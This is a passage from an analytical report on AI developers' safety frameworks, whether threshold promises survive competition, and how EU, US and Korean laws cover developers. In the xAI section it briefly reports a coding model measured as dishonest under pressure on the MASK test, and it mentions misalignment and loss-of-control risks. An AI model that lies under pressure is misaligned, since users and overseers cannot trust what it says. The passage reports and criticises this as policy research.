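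The argument about other people's expectations applies better to developers. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. Without it, the United States would have answered a Soviet missile defence system with some limited countermeasure. Under the treaty, the same system would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship. Similarly, a developer that releases a model above its own published limit will look much worse than one that releases the same model without having set a limit. Employees, customers and regulators can point to the document. This effect begins on the day of publication, long before any model gets near the threshold.

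The expectation is weaker than the treaty version, however, because no other developer gave up anything in return for the promise, so no partner has an obvious right to retaliate. It also depends on outsiders seeing the breach, which they can't do if the company keeps its test results to itself.

Chayes and Chayes thought the best circumstantial evidence that governments feel bound by treaties is the effort they put into the wording, since nobody would negotiate for years over text they expected to ignore. By that standard, G42's four levels of protection and Magic's specific benchmark score are modestly encouraging, because a company that made its promise only for show could have written something vaguer. But as Chayes and Chayes recognised, careful drafting can also be a way of promising less.

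They also defended weak agreements as a possible start to "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". The evidence from AI developers is mixed so far, since they have kept revising their frameworks but have not always made them stricter. In trade, enforcement grew as commitments became much deeper. Downs and colleagues point out that members of the old world trade agreement used its formal sanctions only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation almost automatically. Voluntary AI frameworks have no comparable means of enforcement.

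The managerial argument is therefore a fair reason to give some credit to a developer that tests its models seriously while they are still weak. The promise has probably changed how the company works, and a company that already looks for danger is more likely to notice it in time. The argument is a much weaker reason to believe that the company would hold back a valuable product. Routine and reputation may make that more likely, but a developer that has never faced the choice has provided no evidence of how much.

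## Does a threshold promise hold once the threshold comes near?

Some developers have had to make that choice, or one close to it. Most of them lead the field, and they have been better at keeping promises to add safeguards than promises to stop.

### The case for promising early

In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky argued that a promise about a distant threshold can change what a company does in the meantime. A developer that expects a dangerous capability in a few years can work out what security and protection against jailbreaks it will need by then, and start paying for them. Anthropic said that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. So Anthropic was already paying to meet its commitment before any model reached the threshold.

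Promising early is also easier because the developer has no finished model to hold back, but someone must later carry out the promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for rating models and deciding on deployment. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so this arrangement does not provide an independent check.

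Karnofsky also saw a benefit in the criticism that a published promise invites, because it helps people learn which rules work. But he didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and he wanted regulation to follow. By his account, then, an early promise is more likely to make a company build safeguards than to keep a valuable product off the market.

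### Safeguards at the threshold

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 is the clearest example of a promise kept. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, although it could most easily have evaded the policy by insisting that the model lacked the dangerous capability, a claim few outsiders could have disproved. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky's later account from inside Anthropic that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't believe that the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but as an insider he isn't a neutral witness.

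The release didn't test the harder part of the promise, which under the original policy was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking that promise. Its list of versions also records a revision on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the changes, but a developer that edits its rules a week before a release already knows a great deal about the model they will apply to.

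OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology with ChatGPT agent, but its first High rating for cyberattacks, given to GPT-5.3-Codex, led to a dispute. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards" but conceded later in the report that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz found no ambiguity in the wording.

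OpenAI's defence is troubling even if its reading is correct. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so on that reading the duty depended on a capability it couldn't reliably detect. The duty might never have taken effect, however capable the models became.

Google's dispute was about whether it had to test a model again. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update,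 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which is plausible but unproven.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the company a lot of discretion over when to fully reassess an improved model. A full new assessment is required only if Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google would therefore have to form a view of the risk before it was required to measure it.

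### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's disputed case concerns a model's behaviour, not a dangerous capability. It is still useful evidence because the rule contained a number. The first draft, which xAI (2025) published in February 2025, applied only to future models "not currently in development". In the fuller framework of 20 August, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a system have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

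Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But in the same document, xAI acknowledges that customers can use the model for general chat, and says it ran most of its usual tests for that reason. The framework's limit has no exception for coding models.

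Coding is not an obvious reason for leniency either, since a dishonest model that edits files and runs programs may do more harm than one that only talks. In Meta's framework, coding skill is a reason to apply an honesty threshold. The framework gives an example of a MASK threshold that takes effect once a model can usually complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

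Going by the wording, xAI broke its rule. The watchdog AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy, and Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. A critic told Drew that xAI was trying to violate the policy "quietly", which is a little harsh, since xAI had published the figure itself. The episode supports Karnofsky's point about criticism, because outsiders could compare the two numbers without seeing anything confidential, although xAI had already released the model.

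The breach may have done little harm. The LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If that's right, xAI broke a poor rule. But if xAI thought the rule was poor or too broad, it could have said so and changed it. Instead, xAI (2025) repeated the limit word for word that December, again with no exception for coding.

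The limit may have had some influence in the meantime. Gallagher reports that the later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists 47% for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning switched on and 63% with it off, and xAI's rule didn't specify which mode counted. xAI may have been aiming for the limit, or these results may be a coincidence. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped this limit, along with its limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. It now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, so outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison that exposed the breach.

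### Promises to stop

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026, removing the commitment to pause if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards. The main reason it gave was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

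Anthropic also blamed politics. Firstpost quotes it as saying that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while federal discussion of safety had yet to gain much traction. This is a fair complaint from a company that had hoped others would adopt similar rules. If one careful developer paused, less careful ones might well gain influence.

But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in September 2023, so the competition argument was just as available then. By early 2026 a pause would have cost far more, since Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic's decision fits that prediction, but it also fits the company's own account that it learned acting alone wouldn't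 work. The two explanations are hard to separate because competition makes a pause inconvenient.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. These are useful, mostly ongoing duties. They make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing but don't oblige it to stop.

In July 2026 the outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute campaigns for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, which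 is a reason to check their finding against the companies' own texts. Those texts mostly support it, but some companies gave up more than others.

In April 2026, Meta changed its instruction for models at its critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". For models at the high level, it changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta gave no reason in its change log. It no longer presumes that it will stop first, but it still needs safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower to continue developing a critical model. A developer that couldn't build those safeguards would have to stop.

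Google's promise was weaker to begin with. Its 2024 framework, as Karnofsky quoted it, promised that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols". The second option let Google avoid a pause. OpenAI's early framework was firmer because it barred further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards.

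By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all of these statements depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that each could verify. A joint pause would address Anthropic's concern about competitors, but these statements don't commit any company to act first.

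### Rewriting a promise before it binds

Anthropic dropped its policy on cyberattacks without having breached it. Version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, recognised that models able to automate sophisticated attacks could pose serious risks, but said that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic continued to test for cyber capabilities but had no policy commitment to act on the results. Within months it had a model, Mythos, with dangerous cyber skills.

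Anthropic restricted Mythos even though it had not promised to, and it released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. That is to Anthropic's credit, but if a company will hold back a dangerous model without a promise, it is harder to tell how much promises achieve.

The risk of revision grows with distance from the threshold, because the company has more time to change its promise. Suppose a company has a 30% chance each year of weakening a promise that no model has yet triggered. After three years, the chance that the original promise survives is 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the company would honour a surviving promise four times out of five, the chance that it keeps the original promise when the threshold arrives is about 27%. For a developer one year further from the threshold, that chance falls to 19%. These figures are invented, but the same effect applies to any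 company that can edit its own rules.

A revision made far from the threshold also attracts little attention. Anthropic's change made international news because people thought the promise might soon matter. A company whose models are nowhere near a threshold can remove a rule about halting without disappointing anyone who relied on it. Naver was in that position when it replaced its framework in July 2026.

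Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers, and Google introduced lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. Because the science is young, a company that could never correct its framework would end up with a bad one. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Meta, Google and Anthropic all publish some record of their changes, but xAI's June 2026 framework doesn't mention the limits the company removed.

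thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends Anthropic on this point. Openly abandoning a commitment, he argues, shows more integrity than silently breaking it later or changing the policy just before a release. He's right that candour is better, and outsiders can at least stop relying on a promise once they know it's gone. But an open withdrawal leaves them with no more protection than a broken promise would.

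### When a rival has already released the same capability

A promise can also stop constraining a developer without a change in wording, if the developer counts only the risk that its model adds to what rivals' public models already allow. Amazon's baseline could have this effect, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

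Meta's first framework used this kind of test. A model reached the upper thresholds if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios leading to catastrophe. On a natural reading, a model can't uniquely enable something that a rival's model already enables. In April 2026 Meta changed the main standard from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to", which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. The old phrase still appears in one of the two routes to the critical level, where it describes a model that is "an essential controlling factor".

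The new version also has a "net new" test, under which Meta considers only outcomes that people can't already bring about with existing tools. The test specifies tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a latecomer can't use it to dismiss outcomes that a rival's chatbot already makes possible. Meta has therefore mostly closed the gap in its thresholds, though it also softened what happens when a model crosses one.

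Google also measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. It then considers rivals' models when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if comparable models are no better protected.

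| Framework | What the threshold compares the model with | Where rivals' models can reduce the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the outcome needs this model in particular | In the threshold itself |
| Meta, April 2026 | A world without general-purpose AI | In one route to the critical level |
| Google, April 2026 | A world without generative AI, for misuse | In judging whether safeguards and security are adequate |
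| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for biology | In assessing "marginal risk", according to Anterola and colleagues |

A latecomer can still cross most of these thresholds. What it may avoid is much of the work that should follow.

The argument for such clauses is that once anyone can download a dangerous model, withholding an equally dangerous one does not hinder attackers and deprives honest users of a product. Google adds that its recommended security levels will be of "limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. Whether the argument holds depends on how well the rival guards its model. In the following invented example, an unguarded model would enable 20 serious attacks a year, good safeguards would prevent 19 of them, and attackers use whichever model is easiest to misuse.

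| Equal model already public | Attacks it enables | Added by a second model without safeguards | Added by a second model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| One with good safeguards | 1 | 19 | 1 at most |
| One without safeguards | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The argument works only in the last row. In the second row, the rival's model is just as capable, but an unguarded release would still do nearly all the damage. The second developer therefore has to show that the rival's model is as easy to misuse as its own, as well as equally capable. It can't show either with general benchmark scores.

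Even in the last row, the answer may change over time, because a company that serves its model over the internet can later add safeguards or withdraw it. If the second developer has released unguarded weights by then, the danger remains. Two developers could also each justify an unguarded release by expecting the other to go ahead. Each could say that its own model adds nothing, although together they would be responsible for all 20 attacks.

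Karnofsky suggested a clause of this kind in 2024. An early commitment could let a company stop complying if someone who wasn't complying came close to building a more capable model. He offered it as protection against reckless rivals, and hoped this situation was not imminent because most of the likely leaders had shown interest in if-then commitments. Such a clause might not apply to a leading developer for years, but a developer well behind the frontier nearly always has rivals with more capable models. If just one of those rivals has no framework, as DeepSeek had none in mid-2026, the exception could apply from the day the company makes its promise.

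### What the leaders' conduct suggests about the rest

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause, that a reckless rival would take the lead, is much weaker for a developer behind the frontier. If Cohere or G42 stopped work for six months, no rival would take the lead as a result, because neither company holds it. They can instead say that the leaders have already released equally capable models, which means that almost every developer has one excuse or the other for not stopping.

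The first developers to reach a threshold had to work out the safeguards as they went. A later developer can copy published methods, hire people who have done the work before and buy ready-made filters, so it may spend less to keep a promise to add safeguards. But it may also depend on a single product and have less cash to survive a delay. Companies that release weights, such as Mistral and Z.ai, face the hardest choice, because users can strip out most safeguards. To keep a dangerous model safe, these companies may have to withhold its weights.

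Smaller developers will probably have fewer people able to insist on the rule. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight companies, including Magic and Naver, got 0%. The scores reflect only what the frameworks describe, so a company may have a risk officer it doesn't mention. Still, most of the frameworks don't identify the person who has to tell the chief executive that a launch can't go ahead.

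Outsiders also watch the leaders more closely. Gallagher's cases all concern Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's index includes Mistral and Z.ai, but not Cohere, G42, Magic or Naver. A breach at one of the four omitted companies could go unnoticed for longer, especially if its framework contains no number that critics can check.

xAI may be the best guide to the others, since it is the least clearly a leader of the companies with a record. It published late, missed its own limit within a week and eventually deleted the limit. One company's conduct is thin evidence, and Cohere's business customers might punish behaviour that xAI's tolerated. But the leaders had more money, more safety staff and more critics watching, and even they mostly kept the promises that let them release the model and loosened the ones that might have stopped them. A developer behind the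 frontier that reaches a threshold will probably add safeguards if they are cheap and ready to use. There is much less reason to expect it to hold back its main product.

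## Do laws reach developers that voluntary promises leave free?

A company can't rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite its own safety framework. The European Union, California and South Korea already have laws on advanced AI models in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Whether these laws cover a developer depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations it used to train its model, a test that applies before anyone assesses whether the model is dangerous.

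| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | None | Applied from August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | 1 January 2027 |
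| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | 10^26 operations | None | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach the EU's compute threshold in 29 days and the American and Korean thresholds in 290 days. The EU's rules on systemic risk are therefore much more likely than the American and Korean rules to cover a developer behind the frontier.

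### The EU's systemic-risk line

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). All these companies have copyright duties, and most must also document their models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

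Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. California's law has no similar provision for dangerous models trained with little compute.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so its standard rises as those models improve, as does the Seoul definition of frontier AI. The Act's compute threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, so the gap between the two has grown. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules say they assumed 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules, but estimates suggested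 that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

For now, the EU covers some developers behind the frontier more or less by accident. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Raising the threshold would exempt the weaker developers first.

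### What the Code requires below a threshold

Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. The chapter lists four risks that every covered provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached.

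A provider following the chapter must therefore set danger thresholds, which Cohere's framework and Naver's current one lack. Once its model reaches the top tier, the provider must add a higher one. It chooses the tiers itself, so it could still set them too high. The main check is that it must justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The provider must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. A developer whose models are far below the next tier must therefore state how long it expects them to stay below it. If it forecasts 2029 and reaches the tier in 2027, the AI Office will know that the forecast was wrong. The public may not know, because the provider must give the AI Office the whole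 framework but has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The chapter is also stricter about testing than most of the voluntary frameworks. Testers must elicit a model's capabilities as well as a relevant attacker could, and the provider must leave a safety margin in case they miss something. At least once a year, the provider must also review whether it has followed its own framework and record any lapses. All these duties apply even when a covered model is far from its next tier.

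The chapter reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

| Duty | Ordinary covered model | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Have qualified outsiders evaluate the model | Yes, unless the provider can't find any | No |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Yes | No |
| Update the report on its most capable models every six months | Yes, with exceptions such as an unchanged model | No, if it qualifies for every identified risk |
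| Publish a summary of the report | Where needed to assess or reduce risk | No |
| Report to the AI Office on the model and its risks | Yes | Yes, including proof that the comparison is valid |

To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific danger, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The provider must also have no reason to expect that the model could cause harm in new ways. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, and the provider must have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

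This resembles G42's borrowed rule-outs, but borrowing is much harder here because the provider must know the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards well. A provider automatically meets this condition for its own models, but it would rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model. A developer behind the frontier will therefore usually have to compare its new model with one of its own older ones, and it loses the lighter treatment as soon as it makes a real improvement. Mistral Large 4, for instance, is far stronger than anything Mistral was selling in mid-2025, so it is unlikely to qualify unless Mistral has since put a comparable model through a full assessment.

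Another exemption does depend on rivals' models. The chapter's security measures don't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would usually gain little by stealing such a model. Since the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leaders in early December 2026, the chapter doesn't require most developers further back to protect their weights. It doesn't specify how to treat a model that is weaker overall but better at biology, but it does require signatories to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, so a careful provider would protect that model.

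### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Nvidia, Samsung, G42, Magic and Naver are not on the list.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may choose whether to sign the safety chapter, so a signature doesn't prove that a company has a covered model. If such a provider signs, the Commission expects it to specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to. The public list doesn't show which companies signed on this basis or which models they chose, so it is unclear what Cohere's and IBM's signatures commit them to on safety.

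Mistral and Amazon very probably have covered models. The chapter's drafters gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as examples of models with systemic risk, and Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo score well above both on general benchmarks. If Mistral has a covered model, the law requires it to do much of what it promised at Seoul, including writing a framework. Mistral might have given a framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

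A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but the Act still applies to it. Providers outside the Code must show by other means that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions than signatories.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

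So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and providers of systemic-risk models received further requests about their additional duties, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. No fine or restriction appears to have followed by early December, and the Commission must let a provider respond to its preliminary findings before fining it.

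By October, critics had already faulted the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) raises a problem that matters more for developers near the compute line. The heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much compute they used. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations avoids the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission classifies its model anyway. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check such claims.

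### California, New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's two tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Samsung, IBM and Naver earn far more than that, so their status under the law depends only on compute. A start-up with lower revenue could cross the compute threshold and still avoid the heavier duties.

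The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its models, with details such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part in them. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

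Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking a promise in the framework is therefore unlawful, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the law had applied in August 2025 and xAI had met both tests, the company could have faced a lawsuit as well as bad publicity for releasing a coding model that missed the honesty limit xAI had set.

But California lets developers choose their own thresholds. Suppose a large developer adopted Magic's rule that a score above 50% on a programming benchmark requires it to prepare danger tests or halt. If its model scored 57% and it continued without the tests, it would break the law. If the model scored 46%, SB 53 would require neither step. The same would be true if the company set its threshold too high and a dangerous model scored below it. In both cases, the law would still require the company to publish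 its assessments of catastrophic risk and prohibit it from making materially false statements about them.

A developer can also still rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A legal duty to keep promises may encourage vaguer ones, because a company that promises only to keep risks acceptable is harder to sue than one that promises to stay within a numerical limit. xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, though there is no evidence that the law caused this.

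New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to the trade publication The Paypers, from 1 January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. An auditor can examine a company's testing before any model reaches a threshold, but only at companies large enough for the law to cover.

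### South Korea

*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes two ways that law reaches developers. Article 32 covers "high-performance" systems, those with at least 10^26 operations, and requires their developers to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to monitor safety incidents. Separate articles cover "high-impact" systems because of how people use them, and the businesses concerned must publish their plans for managing risks and protecting users.

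No Korean developer appears to have announced a training run of 10^26 operations, so Article 32 probably doesn't apply to any Korean model yet. Naver is much more likely to have duties under the rules for high-impact services, which don't depend on compute. That may partly explain why its 2026 framework focuses on services.

The penalties are small in any case. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect.

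### A capable model below the compute line

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue releases a model in December 2026 after a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations. The model matches the leading models of June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could not rule out would give serious help with weapons. The first row of the table shows the company's position if it sells the model in all five places. The other rows keep the model's capability the same and change only the compute or the revenue, on the assumption that Illinois uses California's figures.

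| Training operations | Annual revenue | EU | California | New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | $200 million | Documentation and copyright duties | Nothing | Nothing | No Article 32 duties |
| 3 × 10^25 | $200 million | Full assessment of systemic risk | Nothing | Nothing | No Article 32 duties |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Full assessment of systemic risk | Transparency and incident reports | No duty to publish a framework | Article 32 duties |
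| 1.2 × 10^26 | $800 million | Full assessment of systemic risk | The same, plus a framework it must follow | A framework and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois from 2028 | Article 32 duties |

For the model in the first row, no law in the table automatically requires anyone to test whether it can help with weapons. The Commission could try to classify it as having systemic risk, but a model 18 months behind the leaders fits poorly under a definition based on the most advanced models. A voluntary promise to test all its models against a fixed danger threshold would require more of the company than any of these laws.

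The EU's rules make a large difference in the second row. The company would have to set tiers for all four risks, test the model thoroughly and find outside evaluators. It couldn't use Claude Opus 4 as its reference model, because it doesn't know enough about how Anthropic built that model. But the Code wouldn't require it to protect the weights, since people can already download stronger models.

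Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking is an existing model like the one in the first row, and it is about level with Claude Opus 4 in general ability. Its base model uses 22 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's limit. That total excludes later training, which would have to more than double it to exceed the limit.

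A company that adapts another company's open-weight model can stay further below the legal thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. California's definition covers companies that train a frontier model themselves. A developer that catches up by building on another's weights can therefore easily avoid being covered.

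### Why the laws spare smaller developers

The argument for exempting smaller developers is that compliance costs money and could slow innovation. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations of a single risk, and evaluators are expected to have a doctorate or equivalent experience. This expense is small for Google but would be large for a start-up with one product. South Korea's rules on high-impact systems apply to developers of any size, and in a December 2025 survey cited by Lee, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply with the Act.

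The paperwork is getting cheaper. METR (2025) released a free template for a framework, based mainly on the EU's chapter with some material from SB 53, but warned that it might not fully comply with either. Testing costs more, and the exemption from it makes sense as long as a small training run produces a harmless model.

The main objection to a fixed compute line is that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in mid-2025 would take about 8 × 10^24 by the end of 2026, which is under the EU's line. One that took 10^26 would fall below that line after 25 months. The rate is hypothetical, but at any steady rate of improvement, a fixed line will eventually miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

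Leading developers' growing budgets create the opposite problem, because more and more models that are unremarkable for their time pass 10^25. Raising the threshold would spare the developers of those models, but it would also exempt more cheap, dangerous ones. The chapter's drafters suggested that the Commission consider thresholds based on capabilities as well as compute. They also wanted it to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier, which would exempt a dangerous model once the leaders had moved far enough ahead. A fixed capability threshold would avoid that problem, but applying it would require testing small developers' models, which is part of the burden the exemptions were meant to spare them.

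## How could adherence be assessed before any threshold is reached?

The laws don't cover many small developers, so outsiders often have to judge them mostly by their promises and whatever they publish. Researchers and watchdogs have graded AI developers this way several times, but their methods don't reliably distinguish promises a company kept under pressure from promises it never had to act on. An assessor could collect much of the evidence needed to tell them apart before any model reaches a threshold.

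### What existing assessments measure

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded only the text of the twelve published frameworks. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving a firm promise more credit than a phrase such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, which SaferAI had advised, with 24%. Google DeepMind got 20%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A framework that copied the best existing clause for every criterion would score 54%.

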